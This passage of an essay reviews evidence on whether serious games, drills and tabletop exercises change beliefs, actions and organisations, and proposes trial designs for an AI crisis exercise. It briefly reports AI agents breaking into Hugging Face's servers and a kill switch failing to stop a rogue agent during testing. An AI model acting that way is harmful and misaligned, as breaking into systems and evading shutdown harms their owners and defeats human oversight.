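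Ashkinaze and colleagues think the two subjects produced different results mainly because people already had firmer opinions about science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite cybersecurity in the previous two years. Political ideology explained 3.9 per cent of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7 per cent for satellite cybersecurity. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the subject shifted their attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with those who read the expert's story, while people who knew more barely shifted.

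This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also measured attitudes differently. The first asked only two questions about policy attitudes. One was how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade, and a story about future cuts gives people little reason to change their answer. The second asked seven questions, about how important satellite cybersecurity was, how much to spend on it, and whether the participant would vote against politicians who cut it. Ashkinaze and colleagues changed the questions because they couldn't tell whether the first experiment had left attitudes unchanged or had failed to measure the ones that changed. They found little sign that other differences between the experiments explained the different results, but they didn't test the explanation directly by deliberately varying how settled people's opinions were.

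The format may also have caused some of the trouble. In the science experiment, about 13 per cent of the criticisms came from people who had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about AI taking over factories would probably attract more complaints like this.

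Neither experiment was about AI risk, and it isn't clear which of their two subjects AI resembles more. AI is often in the news, and many people have strong opinions about it, as they do about public spending. But few have thought about who should be able to shut down a data centre. An exercise might therefore change players' views on particular measures more easily than their general opinion of AI.

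Unlike players in a tabletop exercise, users of the As-If Machine also write about themselves, with their own jobs and families. If the effect on closeness depends on that, games about presidents may have a smaller effect. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested their system as a whole, so they can't say whether the effect came from the personal details, the opening scene or the act of writing. They also collected the answers immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

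### A game about Swiss energy

Researchers have had longer to study games about other subjects, and the evidence there is stronger. The best test of whether a game can change the general public's opinions comes from Switzerland. In *Ensured Energy*, an online game described by Simpson, Jones and colleagues (2025), the player manages the country's energy supply until 2050. Over ten turns she builds power plants, imports electricity and tries to get policies accepted, while heatwaves and other shocks disrupt her plans. Every choice has drawbacks, so no single answer is best.

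The researchers invited 6,000 residents chosen at random from official records. They randomly divided the 2,024 who answered a first set of questions into two groups. They invited one group to play before answering a second set, while the other could play only after answering it. This is much closer to a fair test than the Harvard survey, because both groups came from the general population and answered the same questions, and only one had a chance to play in between.

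Brückmann, El-Ajou and Stadelmann-Steffen (2026), in *When citizens and researchers learn from a serious game*, found that the game they studied had no significant general effect on support for energy policies. It also did not change people's sense that they, or society, could do anything about energy. It did shift support for expanding particular energy sources in the direction the game implied.

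That last finding fits the guess that players change their minds about specific measures before they change their general outlook. It also gives the sceptics some support, because if players come to favour whatever works well in the game, the designer's assumptions about costs and building times are influencing their opinions on energy. In this case, at least, the designers had fitted their model to official Swiss statistics.

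Many people in the game group hardly played, though, which makes the group's average hard to interpret. Only about a quarter played intensively, which Simpson and colleagues define as at least seven of the ten turns. If the game moved those people by 0.4 SD and everyone else by nothing, the group's average would move by only 0.1 SD. A simple comparison of the people who finished the survey (751 in the game group and 1,007 in the other) would be likely to miss an effect that small, since it has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.14 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would improve the odds somewhat.

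The imbalance between the 751 people in the game group and the 1,007 in the other group is a problem. If the two groups started at about the same size, roughly a quarter of the game group never finished the survey, while almost everyone in the other group did. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in energy. The median age was 40 among people who engaged with the game and 51 among the rest, and people worried about the climate were somewhat more likely to play. Some people couldn't play because they opened the game on a phone and it worked only on computers.

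The study is therefore better evidence about the effect of offering a game to the public than about the effect of playing one. For anyone planning a mass AI game, the effect of the offer is at least as important.

### Feeling more without believing more

*Ensured Energy* is mostly about management, so it might be a poor test of the idea that people need to feel a danger. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (Muradova and Beauvais, 2025) tested a game that aims directly at the emotions. For 17 to 20 minutes, the player makes choices as herself a century from now, living through floods, fires, drought, coastal erosion and food shortages. Muradova and Beauvais randomly assigned some of their 1,738 participants in Britain and 1,290 in the United States to play a fantasy game instead, about a hero who fights winged beasts.

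The climate game affected players emotionally. In Britain, it raised a measure of empathy and concern by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its players also reported more sadness, guilt and helplessness than players of the fantasy game. Muradova and Beauvais report that 72 per cent of climate game players said they had imagined how their future selves would feel, compared with 49 per cent of fantasy game players.

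But the game did little to change people's beliefs about climate change or their support for policies. The main change was that British players became more willing to discuss the subject. Nearly everyone had read half a page about climate change before playing, including most of those whose game was about fighting winged beasts. The comparison therefore mainly shows what the game added to a short text, which was a lot of emotion but very little change in belief.

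This result is a serious problem for the argument that a game works because players feel the danger. An organiser who saw sadness and concern on players' faces could easily conclude that the game had changed their minds. The result may not fully apply to AI exercises, though. Most of the players had probably made up their minds about climate change years earlier, and they played alone, with nobody to bargain with or betray.

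### World Climate

World Climate adds negotiation with other people. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) covers 39 sessions held in eight countries between 2015 and 2017. The 2,042 participants were aged from 11 to over 75 and included school pupils, business students and members of the public.

Participants form six delegations, such as China, the European Union and a group of developing countries, and negotiate a climate agreement. They enter their pledges into a computer model, which immediately shows the likely warming by 2100. In the organisers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short, often leaving the world about 3.3 °C warmer. The players ask why, and the facilitator uses the model to explain. The players then negotiate again, and a debrief follows.

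After the session, participants knew more about climate change and felt more urgency and more hope. They also wanted to learn more and said they intended to do more. The people whose sense of urgency grew most also tended to show the largest increases in wanting to learn and act, but gains in knowledge weren't linked to either. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets gained as much as those who supported it, which suggests that the game didn't only affect people who already agreed.

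These results look much better than those of the two randomised experiments. One explanation is that negotiating face to face, as in most AI exercises, may change beliefs when clicking through a game alone does not. Another is that World Climate had no comparison group. Each session opens with a briefing on rising seas, extreme weather and failing crops, and a lecture with the same slides might have produced much of the gain. Some sessions were compulsory in courses unrelated to climate, and Rooney-Varga and colleagues used these to check whether only enthusiasts improved. That is a good check, but it can't show how the same students would have answered after the lecture alone.

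World Climate also uses a computer model that closely reproduces the historical record since 1850, so players learn something true when its results show that their pledges aren't enough. Researchers can then score players' answers to a climate quiz as right or wrong. No AI exercise has an equivalent yet, and nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a change in players' beliefs about AI would show that the exercise was persuasive, but not that it had made them more accurate.

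### A trial that could settle it

A trial of an AI exercise would need random assignment, players in the same room, and comparison groups that receive the same information in cheaper ways. It would be larger than anything the designers have published, but not very large compared with medical trials or even online surveys.

The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For 0.3 SD, a little less than the As-If Machine's advantage over a story on closeness, the usual formula is

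2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175 people in each group.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. As a check, the same formula gives about 300 people for an effect of 0.23 SD, which is what Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for.

That would be enough if everyone played alone, but people in the same session tend to give similar answers. If 5 per cent of the variation in answers comes from which session people attended, the number of people has to rise by a factor of 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.05, or 1.55. That makes about 270 people, or 23 sessions of 12.

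The trial could have four arms.

| Arm | What people do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI exercise | Play RAND's rogue-agent crisis for two hours | 276, in 23 sessions |
| Talk | Hear an expert explain the same crisis and the same facts, then ask questions, for two hours | 276, in 23 sessions |
| Reading | Read the same story and facts alone | 175 |
| Unrelated exercise | Play a two-hour exercise about a flood, with the same facilitators | 276, in 23 sessions |

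This comes to 1,003 people and 69 sessions, only about a third more sessions than RAND ran in roughly its first year. Paying the participants for two and a half hours at an invented rate of $25 an hour would cost about $63,000. Payment would probably also mean that a larger share of them stayed until the end than in the Swiss game.

The flood exercise shows whether spending a pleasant afternoon with others imagining a disaster makes people more worried about everything. The talk and the reading show whether an organiser needs an exercise at all. If players' beliefs moved more than those of the flood group but no more than those of the readers, the change would be due to the information rather than the exercise.

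Comparing an exercise with a talk is also the harder test to pass. Suppose the talk moves people by 0.3 SD and the exercise by 0.45. Detecting the difference of 0.15 would take four times as many people, or about 90 sessions in each of the two arms. The 23-session version could miss it, but if that version found no difference at all, it would still rule out an advantage for the exercise of much more than 0.2 SD. That would be worth knowing before anyone spent money on thousands of sessions.

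The 5 per cent figure may be too low for AI exercises in which players' choices or dice change the ending. A group whose game ends in catastrophe probably leaves in a different mood from one whose game ends in a treaty. If sessions accounted for 10 per cent of the variation, the exercise would need 31 groups instead of 23. Using RAND's fixed storyline would limit these differences between groups. Several facilitators should run the sessions, since a trial with only one would partly measure how persuasive that person is.

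Asking the main questions beforehand would make the trial more sensitive. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, for example, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number of participants needed. The organiser should ask these questions a week or two earlier, mixed in with questions on other subjects, so that people don't arrive knowing which beliefs she hopes to change.

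The survey should include the Harvard question about catastrophe, the As-If Machine's questions about closeness, and a factual quiz. It should also ask about a danger that none of the arms mentions, such as an asteroid strike. If players also become more worried about asteroids, the exercise probably frightened them in general without teaching them much about AI. A few questions on policy measures, such as emergency off switches or a hotline to Beijing, would test whether specific opinions change more easily than general ones, as they did in Switzerland.

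## Whether changed beliefs last and lead to action

A survey at the end of a session can't show what players will believe a month later, or whether they will act on those beliefs. None of the AI surveys described so far shows what people did in the following weeks.

"Action" is also harder to define for AI than for a flood. Someone who leaves an exercise worried could do at least four things.

| Action | How a researcher could check it |
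|---|---|
| Contact her representative about AI | Copies of the messages |
| Comment on a draft rule during a public consultation | Published submissions |
| Change how she uses AI, for example by checking its medical advice elsewhere | A diary or the app's records |
| Prepare her home for an outage, with water, cash and phone numbers on paper | A photograph of the cupboard |

Writing to a politician or joining a consultation could reduce the danger from AI, but only if enough people do it or somebody in power listens. Checking a chatbot's advice and storing water would help a person's household but would not stop a dangerous AI.

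### Games about floods and earthquakes

Researchers who study natural disasters have worked on this problem for longer but have made little progress. In *Gamified Disaster Education*, Heidenreich, Kox and colleagues reviewed 132 papers from 2007 to 2025 on serious games about hazards such as floods and earthquakes. Only 42 of the papers tested whether a game affected its players. Of those, 34 compared players before and after, 8 had a control group, 5 followed players up later, and only 1 reported what people did.

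In one case, people who had played a game about local flooding later formed a community flood partnership. But people willing to play a game about their own river may have been likely to form one anyway.

Most of the studies that tested knowledge found that players learned something. Games looked less impressive when researchers compared them with cheaper methods. In New Zealand, players became more confident that they could cope with an earthquake, but so did people who read a leaflet. In a Turkish study, players learned more than people taught by traditional methods, but people who did a drill learned the most. In a later study by the same two researchers, a game left people less motivated to prepare for earthquakes than traditional teaching did.

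Heidenreich and colleagues don't report the results of the five follow-ups separately, so their review doesn't show how long any gains last. They also suspect that researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, since few papers report any. In a typical evaluation, *Evaluating the immediate impact of a risk awareness activity*, Calvello, Gargiulo and colleagues (2025) gave players of a landslide game questionnaires before and after playing. They report better "knowledge retention", but a test straight after a game can't show how much players remember later.

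Research on programmes other than games doesn't help much. *Social support, educational, and behavioral modification interventions for improving household disaster preparedness* (Amberson, Heagele and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of programmes that try to get households ready for disasters. It found an improvement of about half a standard deviation in what people did to prepare, but rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. It found no clear effect on emergency supplies, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large fall or a very large rise.

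Lasting change is possible, though. *Integrating mental health and disaster preparedness in intervention* reports a randomised trial in Haitian communities that had lived through earthquakes and floods. Participants in a programme that combined mental health support with disaster preparation were doing more to prepare three to four months later, and still were after seven to eight months. The programme wasn't a game, and its participants needed little persuading that the danger was real. But the trial shows that researchers can follow people for most of a year, even in difficult conditions.

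### How a scenario became a yearly drill

The Great ShakeOut, an earthquake drill that began in southern California, is the most complete example of a scenario turned into a mass public exercise. About 300 experts, led by the US Geological Survey (USGS), worked out what a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the San Andreas fault would do to roads, pipes, buildings and the economy. USGS's *The ShakeOut Scenario* (2008) covers eight counties and sets the earthquake at 10 a.m. on 13 November 2008, so that everyone could rehearse for the same moment.

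The state of California then built a large emergency management exercise on the scenario, and the campaign included a two-day tabletop. For the public, a coalition called the Earthquake Country Alliance organised a drill in which, at a set time, people dropped to the floor, took cover under a table and held on to it. *Great ShakeOut Earthquake Drills* (Benthien, Wood and Long, 2016) reports that 5.4 million people in southern California took part. The drill became an annual event, spread to other states and countries, and had more than 43 million participants in 2015.

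Unlike most AI exercises, the public part of ShakeOut needs no facilitator or adjudicator, so it could grow quickly once experts had written the scenario. Institutions also do much of the recruiting. OMSI's *ShakeOut 2023 Museum Wide Drill Report* (2024), from a science museum in Oregon, cites official figures showing that over 90 per cent of 578,506 registered people took part through a school, college or university. An AI exercise in schools would also reach people who would never volunteer for one.

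Some of ShakeOut's methods would be risky to copy for AI exercises. In *ShakeOut Scenario 20 years Later* (2026), Lucy Jones, the seismologist who led the scenario, advises against using probabilities and tells organisers to "keep the fights internal". This is reasonable for earthquakes. The USGS puts the chance of a magnitude 6.7 or larger earthquake in southern California within 30 years at 99.7 per cent, so leaving out the number misleads nobody about whether to prepare. But AI experts disagree about whether the disaster in a scenario will happen at all, and an organiser who hid that disagreement would leave out the main thing a beginner needs to know.

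### What people did after the drill

A month after the first ShakeOut earthquake drill, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 3,068 adults who had signed up for it. USC Annenberg's *Lear Center evaluates impact of "Great Southern California ShakeOut" earthquake drill* (2009) compares those who did the drill with those who signed up but didn't.

| Outcome | Did the drill | Signed up only |
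|---|---|---|
| Practised other parts of their disaster plan | 49% | 27% |
| Helped others prepare | 46% | 18% |
| Remembered at least part of the main message | 48% | 38% |
| Got the top score on knowledge questions | 48% | 37% |

The gaps in behaviour are larger than those in knowledge, but the drill may have caused only part of the difference. People organised enough to take part in it are probably also more likely to have practised the rest of their plans.

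The absolute numbers were poor for a campaign of this size. Only 12 per cent of the people surveyed called themselves very well prepared, and only 22 per cent could recall "Drop, Cover and Hold On" without a prompt. Another 22 per cent endorsed a debunked method of crouching beside large furniture. The researchers blamed the confusion on the campaign's scope, which included more than 30 organisations and several overlapping booklets. A public exercise on AI would probably cause more confusion, because AI has many possible dangers.

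*Who Participates in the Great ShakeOut?* (Adams, Karlin and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 2,052 people, about 11 per cent of those on the register, five months after the drill. Compared with people who had done very little, those who had only done the drill knew more about what to do in an earthquake, but they were no more confident that they could prepare or that preparing would help. People who had done the drill and also tended to have gone to planning meetings, practised a plan or helped others were more confident. The meetings may have raised their confidence, but people who were already confident may also have been more likely to go. The researchers also asked whether people agreed that securing furniture would make a home safer, but finding out whether they had secured their own would require inspecting their homes.

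The best evidence on behaviour comes from New Zealand, where earthquakes are common enough for researchers to check whether people do what they practised. Massey University's *Drop, cover and hold for ShakeOut 2021* (2021) describes a survey conducted 11 months after the ShakeOut earthquake drill. QuakeCoRE's *Can we make communities more resilient after earthquakes?* gives the results for 1,510 people. Those who had taken part in the drill were more likely to have several days' water at home and an emergency bag at work, and to have dropped, covered and held on in a real earthquake.

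This outcome matters most, but few evaluations of any exercise come close to measuring it. The survey still relies on what people remember doing. People who had taken part also made up 68 per cent of the sample, while only about 30 per cent of New Zealanders took part in those years, so the survey probably attracted people who cared about earthquakes. The learning was also narrow, since about half of the sample knew what to do indoors, where people usually practise, but only 14 per cent knew what to do outside.

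Many people who had learned the right action also gave reasons for not taking it. *Evaluation of the ShakeOut earthquake drill and use of protective actions* (Vinnell, Becker and Johnston, 2021) found that most participants who didn't take cover in a real earthquake said it was too short or too weak. But nobody can know how long or strong the shaking will be when it starts, and the advice is to take cover before it gets strong. *Knowledge, perceptions, and behavioral responses to earthquake early warning* (Vinnell, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a later survey of 3,150 people after two real earthquake alerts on Android phones, found that few had used the warning time to protect themselves.

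More than 9,000 volunteers observed people during New Zealand's ShakeOut earthquake drill. *Exploring Why People Do Not Perform the ShakeOut Drill in New Zealand* (McBride, Becker and Johnston, 2019) reports that almost 40 per cent of the people observed did not take part despite having registered, which the observers often attributed to embarrassment. Sign-up totals, such as the 765,000 in *ShakeOut 2025* (2025) from NEMA, New Zealand's emergency management agency, may therefore overstate how many people do the drill.

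Embarrassment can also deter people from checking whether a voice is an AI clone. Calling back to check an unusual order, as Reddish recommends for fire crews, feels rude if the caller really is the boss. Reading about voice cloning doesn't remove that feeling, but practising the call a few times might.

### Fear without a next step

Concern leads to action only if a person also believes that some action would work and that she can carry it out. Psychologists call these beliefs outcome efficacy and self-efficacy. A woman may be terrified of earthquakes and still not store water, because she thinks that her building would collapse anyway or that she has nowhere to put the bottles.

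Benthien and colleagues describe two randomised trials that support this. In a Red Cross study, people who saw pictures of what to do prepared more, while those who saw pictures of disasters prepared less. In a study in southern California, preparation increased among people who felt able to prepare and fell among everyone else. Michele Wood, who evaluated ShakeOut, concludes in Cal State Fullerton's *Studying Seismic Safety* (2011) that the idea that people must be scared into acting is "simply not true".

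*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 papers on messages designed to frighten people, covering more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. They worked better when they told people that they could act and that acting would help. They also worked better when they recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly, according to *There is something to fear* (University of Illinois, 2015).

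The two earthquake trials and the larger review can both be right, because an average over many subjects can be positive even if pictures of collapsed buildings, shown without advice, put some people off. Whether or not this explains the difference, an organiser should give people something to do. A single task, such as sending a message to a representative, will probably work better than a new habit, such as checking every answer a chatbot gives.

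An invented example illustrates why giving players a credible step to take matters more than making a scenario scarier. Suppose 60 of 100 players leave worried, and 10 per cent of those know of a step that they could take and think would work. Then 6 people might act. A scarier scenario that worried 90 players would raise that number to 9, while keeping the milder scenario but giving half of the worried players such a step would raise it to 30.

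Seeing other people act also seems to help. In a national telephone survey of about 3,300 Americans, summarised by Benthien and colleagues, information about what others had done to prepare was the strongest motivator. The survey can't prove that this information led people to prepare, because people who prepare may notice more of what their neighbours are doing. But it suggests that players should decide what to do before they go home, in front of the rest of the group.

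### The missing step for AI

An earthquake drill has a great advantage over an AI exercise because getting under a table protects people, while nothing in an ordinary house would protect them from an AI that has taken over factories. World Climate's players said they intended to do more about climate change, and they had familiar options, such as flying less. Someone who has just played through a global AI disaster may go home frightened and with no idea what to do.

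Organisers could deal with this by choosing scenarios about smaller dangers, such as cloned voices or a failed payment system. A household can prepare for these by agreeing on a password or keeping some cash, and these steps make sense even if the cause turns out to be a human criminal or a storm rather than AI. Organisers might be tempted to attach the same advice to a scenario about losing control of advanced AI, where it would be almost useless.

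Most of the useful steps against the larger dangers are political, and a governance map could supply some of the information people need to take them. A player who wants the government to be able to shut down a data centre needs to know who could give it that power, whether a bill exists, and when anyone will next discuss it. The MIT map could help an organiser find bills that are still proposals, which a letter might change.

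Besides knowing whom to write to, a player has to believe that writing is worth the trouble, and a map of documents gives her no reason to think so. The organiser could provide a single page with the legislator's name, the hearing date and one real example of a rule that changed after public comments, then leave ten minutes at the end for people to write. To keep this from becoming a lobbying exercise, the page should also give the best argument against the bill, and players should be free to oppose it.

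### Whether political support is enough

An organiser could fairly object that people need governments and companies to protect them from AI, since households can't be expected to do it themselves. On this view, an exercise that makes the public more willing to support such protection has already achieved something, even if no player makes any emergency preparations at home.

ShakeOut's own history supports this. Most of the outcomes that Jones credits to the scenario are policies. Los Angeles adopted a seismic safety plan in 2014 and made owners strengthen concrete buildings and blocks with weak ground floors. Owners there have since strengthened more than 15,000 dangerous buildings, and six nearby cities have passed similar rules for weak ground floors. These changes protect even tenants who have never heard of the drill. Jones also lists failures. All of the region's imported water still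 crosses the San Andreas fault without safeguards, and petroleum pipelines still cross it without shutoff valves.

Jones is judging her own project, and other things may have contributed to the laws. The more important doubt is whether the public had much to do with them. Officials and engineers could have read the scenario and acted on it without millions of people taking part in a drill. If so, ShakeOut is evidence that showing a good scenario to a mayor can work, but much weaker evidence that a mass exercise builds support. It would help to know whether people who did the drill were more willing than their neighbours to pay for the building work.

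Public support also has to reach policymakers. Suppose 100,000 Americans play an AI exercise and 30,000 of them come to favour emergency shutdown powers. They would be about one American in 11,000, far too few to show up in a national poll. If they all phoned their representatives, each of the 435 House offices would get about 69 calls on average, and would probably notice. An exercise of this size therefore depends on players acting on their new views, unless they are unusually influential. An exercise that reached tens of millions could matter through public opinion alone.

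### What to measure afterwards

To settle this, researchers would have to contact players again after a month and after about six months, along with a comparison group exposed to the same news. They should repeat the original questions about belief and ask about support for specific measures, stating drawbacks such as slower access to new AI tools. If the players' support was still higher than the comparison group's after six months, the political argument would hold even if players had done little themselves. If it had fallen to the comparison group's level, the exercise's effect on support would have been temporary.

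Researchers need better evidence of action than people's own reports. With participants' permission, they could give each one a personal link for writing to a representative or commenting on a draft rule, and count the messages sent. They should count messages on every side, including those opposing a bill, because the question is whether people act.

The trial should also test the single page separately. One group would play the exercise, a second would play it and receive the page, and a third would only read the page. Suppose that within three months, 5 per cent of the people who only played had written to somebody, compared with 10 per cent of those who also got the page. Detecting that difference would take about 430 people in each group if everyone played alone. If people in the same session influence each other as much as in the earlier example, it would take about 670 people in each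 of the two playing groups, or 56 sessions of 12 per group. If people who only read the page wrote as often as those who played and read it, organisers who want letters could hand out the page without running the exercise.

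## Whether organisations change after an exercise

An organisation can act on an exercise even if none of the players writes to a politician. For example, a hospital can rewrite its emergency plan, or a shop can get the password it needs to switch off its chatbot. When organisers report this kind of success, they may mean that staff feel readier, that the organisation has rewritten its plans, or that it has performed better in a real crisis. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

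The easiest change to show after an exercise is that participants feel better prepared. After a pandemic tabletop exercise described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but even a widely shared belief in a country's readiness can be wrong. Heather Hallett, who chairs Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19, writes in *Module 1 report* (2024) that in 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed the country was among the best prepared in the world for a pandemic. She concludes that it was ill prepared, although it had been running relevant exercises since at least 2003.

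A new plan is stronger evidence of change, because anyone can compare it with the old one. But an organisation may not follow its plan in a crisis. Britain had a pandemic strategy dating from 2011, and Hallett found that the government virtually abandoned it as soon as the real pandemic arrived.

### A playbook for AI attacks

The best-documented AI case began on 13 June 2024, when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held a four-hour tabletop exercise at a Microsoft building in Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry responded to a simulated security incident involving a system that uses AI. The scenario had three modules, each with its own injects and questions, and participants had to work out what to tell each other and when. WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from a security network for water utilities, adds that the scenario document lists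 "desired discussion outcomes". Such a list helps a facilitator keep the discussion on track, but it makes reaching those outcomes less impressive.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, hosted a second exercise. Cisco, which took part, describes it as a way to refine the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations already using AI. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025, shortly after its target of the end of 2024. CISA credited about 150 specialists from the two exercises and promised regular updates.

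In *Thoughts*, the participant josephtlucas praised the exercise and supported the project but thought it started from too vague a question, because "information sharing" covers many kinds of information and many pairs of organisations. *Thoughts* argues that the organisers should first have asked what each party lacked and what would persuade others to provide it. Perhaps the channels already existed, and companies didn't use them because sharing seemed riskier than staying quiet.

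A company that finds somebody has tampered with its AI model may be reluctant to report it, even if a playbook says whom to contact. The group it is supposed to tell may include its customers, who could leave, and its competitors, who could tell those customers. A tabletop exercise is a poor way to discover this problem, because players lose nothing by sharing invented secrets.

The same participant doubted that an AI incident differs much from any other security incident, and expected fields such as finance and health care to adapt their existing procedures. Participants in the June exercise had concluded otherwise. If this participant is right, though, CISA may have written a second plan when a few additions to the first would have been enough.

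Organisations had chances to use the playbook in real incidents in 2026. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and a hacker used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. No public account of either incident appears to show anyone using the playbook. This is only weak evidence against it, since companies seldom publish whom they called, and a Korean bank might not turn to an American document. CISA could settle the matter by publishing how many reports it received under the playbook, how soon after discovery they came, and whether it warned other companies in time. For now, the playbook shows that exercises can contribute to a new plan, but there is not yet enough public information to show that the plan helps.

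### Nineteen animal welfare leaders

Sentient Futures, a group that works to make the future better for animals, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for animal advocates in Warsaw in September 2025. Their movement had barely begun to plan for AI, and the group wanted to find out whether the movement's usual strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. The exercise had four rounds over three hours. Its scenario began in January 2029, with China promoting AI-run farms for caged chickens at home and in Africa. Players took the roles of governments, AI companies, farming businesses, funders, journalists and animal advocates.

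| What the advocates tried | What happened in the game |
|---|---|
| Huge campaigns in Africa against the Chinese farms | Little effect, because the chicken was cheap and easy to get |
| An undercover investigation in China | It failed |
| A strike by vegan employees of an AI company | It worked until AGI could replace them, and the US government ordered the company to fire them |
| Agreeing measures of animal welfare with farming companies | The work stalled, with no law or retailer to enforce it |
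| A coalition of welfare and rights groups | It helped when funders withdrew and the government froze some groups' charitable status |

The organisers concluded that advocates should build relationships with AI companies, prepare for sudden donations from those companies' newly rich employees, and present their aims in terms of food security. One participant left thinking that the movement should stop repeating what worked in the past ten years and plan around what will work in the next five.

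These are specific enough to act on, but the game tested the old strategies under unfavourable conditions. Another participant thought the animal groups were badly underprepared and doubted that anybody had worked out a strategy beforehand. A campaign invented in a few minutes may fail where one planned over two years would succeed. The organisers also said they would push players to spend more of their actions on animals next time, because the race between the United States and China had dominated the game.

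No published account appears to show that any of the 19 later changed their organisation's strategy. Sentient Futures released its materials so that other groups could run the game, but that doesn't show that it worked. More than a year has passed, so Sentient Futures could now ask each of the 19 to name one decision that the game changed and to provide a supporting document, such as a job advertisement or a budget. It should put a similar question to 19 leaders who weren't in Warsaw, because AI has advanced so quickly since the game that many of them have probably changed their plans too.

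### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies hold their own crisis exercises, but outsiders know very little about them. An Axios report from October 2026, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely such event is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

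A company could use such an exercise to find out whether it can stop its own system. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. But according to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives think regulation can't pass now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster.

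Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* describes the aim as briefing Congress before anger drives the legislation. This aim has some merit, because frightened legislators may write bad laws and will need explanations from people who understand the technology. For instance, Axios reports that a compulsory kill switch has support from both parties and some companies, but experts question whether anyone could switch off every AI system. News coverage can also muddle the facts. Axios attributed the South Korean bank breaches to a hacker using AI tools, but the Digital Trends article blamed rogue AI agents.

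The companies might be partly to blame for the disaster. If they arrive in Congress the next morning with rehearsed arguments and draft clauses, and nobody else has prepared, the law may protect them better than it protects the public. An exercise could then help a company and leave everyone else worse off. Companies could address this concern by publishing now the rules they would support after a disaster, while their critics have time to read them. Congressional staff and consumer groups could also hold exercises without the companies, and RAND's published recommendations would be a reasonable starting point.

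None of the three articles gives results from the drills, so they don't show whether any company found or fixed a fault in its emergency plans.

### What health services have learned

Hospitals and public health agencies have studied their exercises for much longer. A 2017 review by Skryabina et al. covered 86 studies, about three-quarters of them American. Participants usually knew more afterwards and felt more confident. The benefit organisations reported most often was finding gaps in their plans or procedures. Only a few studies looked at later work or a real emergency, and the reviewers called the evidence on long-term effects "very limited".

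Newer reviews have found much the same. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies with lessons about designing better exercises, but only six described their methods well enough to meet more than half of the quality criteria. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) found 13 studies of tabletops about treating large numbers of injured people before they reach hospital, and most of the studies ended when the exercise did.

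| What the researchers measured | Studies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| What participants thought of the exercise | 10 |
| What they learned | 10 |
| How well they performed during it | 8 |
| What they did afterwards in their real work | 2 |
| What changed in the organisation or its results | 3 |

(A study can appear in more than one row.)

One of the two studies of real work followed 16 doctors in Sweden, some of whom later took on jobs such as coordinating their department's emergency planning. The other is much more informative because a real disaster happened within weeks of the exercises.

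On 22 March 2017, 108 health managers and staff in Manchester took part in Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop about an incident with around 400 casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff acted out in real time their response to a bombing and shooting at the airport. Both exercises tested a new plan that told each hospital in advance how many casualties it would receive. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment.

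For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing, and interviewed 21 of them. Their results distinguish between feeling ready and performing well.

| Answer | Took part in an exercise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them (average rating) | 3.61 | 3.06 |
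| How well they had performed (average rating) | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Followed the emergency plan | 79% | 79% |
| The response had shown up limits in the plan | 86% | 64% |
| Understood how their organisation would deal with those limits | 89% | 62% |

People who had taken part in an exercise felt significantly better trained than those who had not, but the small difference in how the two groups rated their own performance could easily be due to chance. With 36 people in one group and 50 in the other, the survey was probably too small to detect a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations.

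The comparison may also hide a benefit, because the two groups worked side by side. Staff who had been at Socrates guided colleagues who hadn't, and both groups worked under the plan the exercises had tested. Interviewees said managers trusted this plan on the night because it had worked at Socrates, and ambulance controllers didn't have to ring round the hospitals to find space. One responder credited the exercise for their decision to keep room in the operating theatres for head injuries.

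These accounts are the best evidence here that an exercise can improve a real response. But Skryabina and colleagues go too far in calling it "strong objective evidence". All of it is self-reported, and responders who valued the exercises may have been keener to answer. The eight-week gap was also unusually short, and one worker who went into "training mode" after an initial panic wasn't sure the same would have happened six months later.

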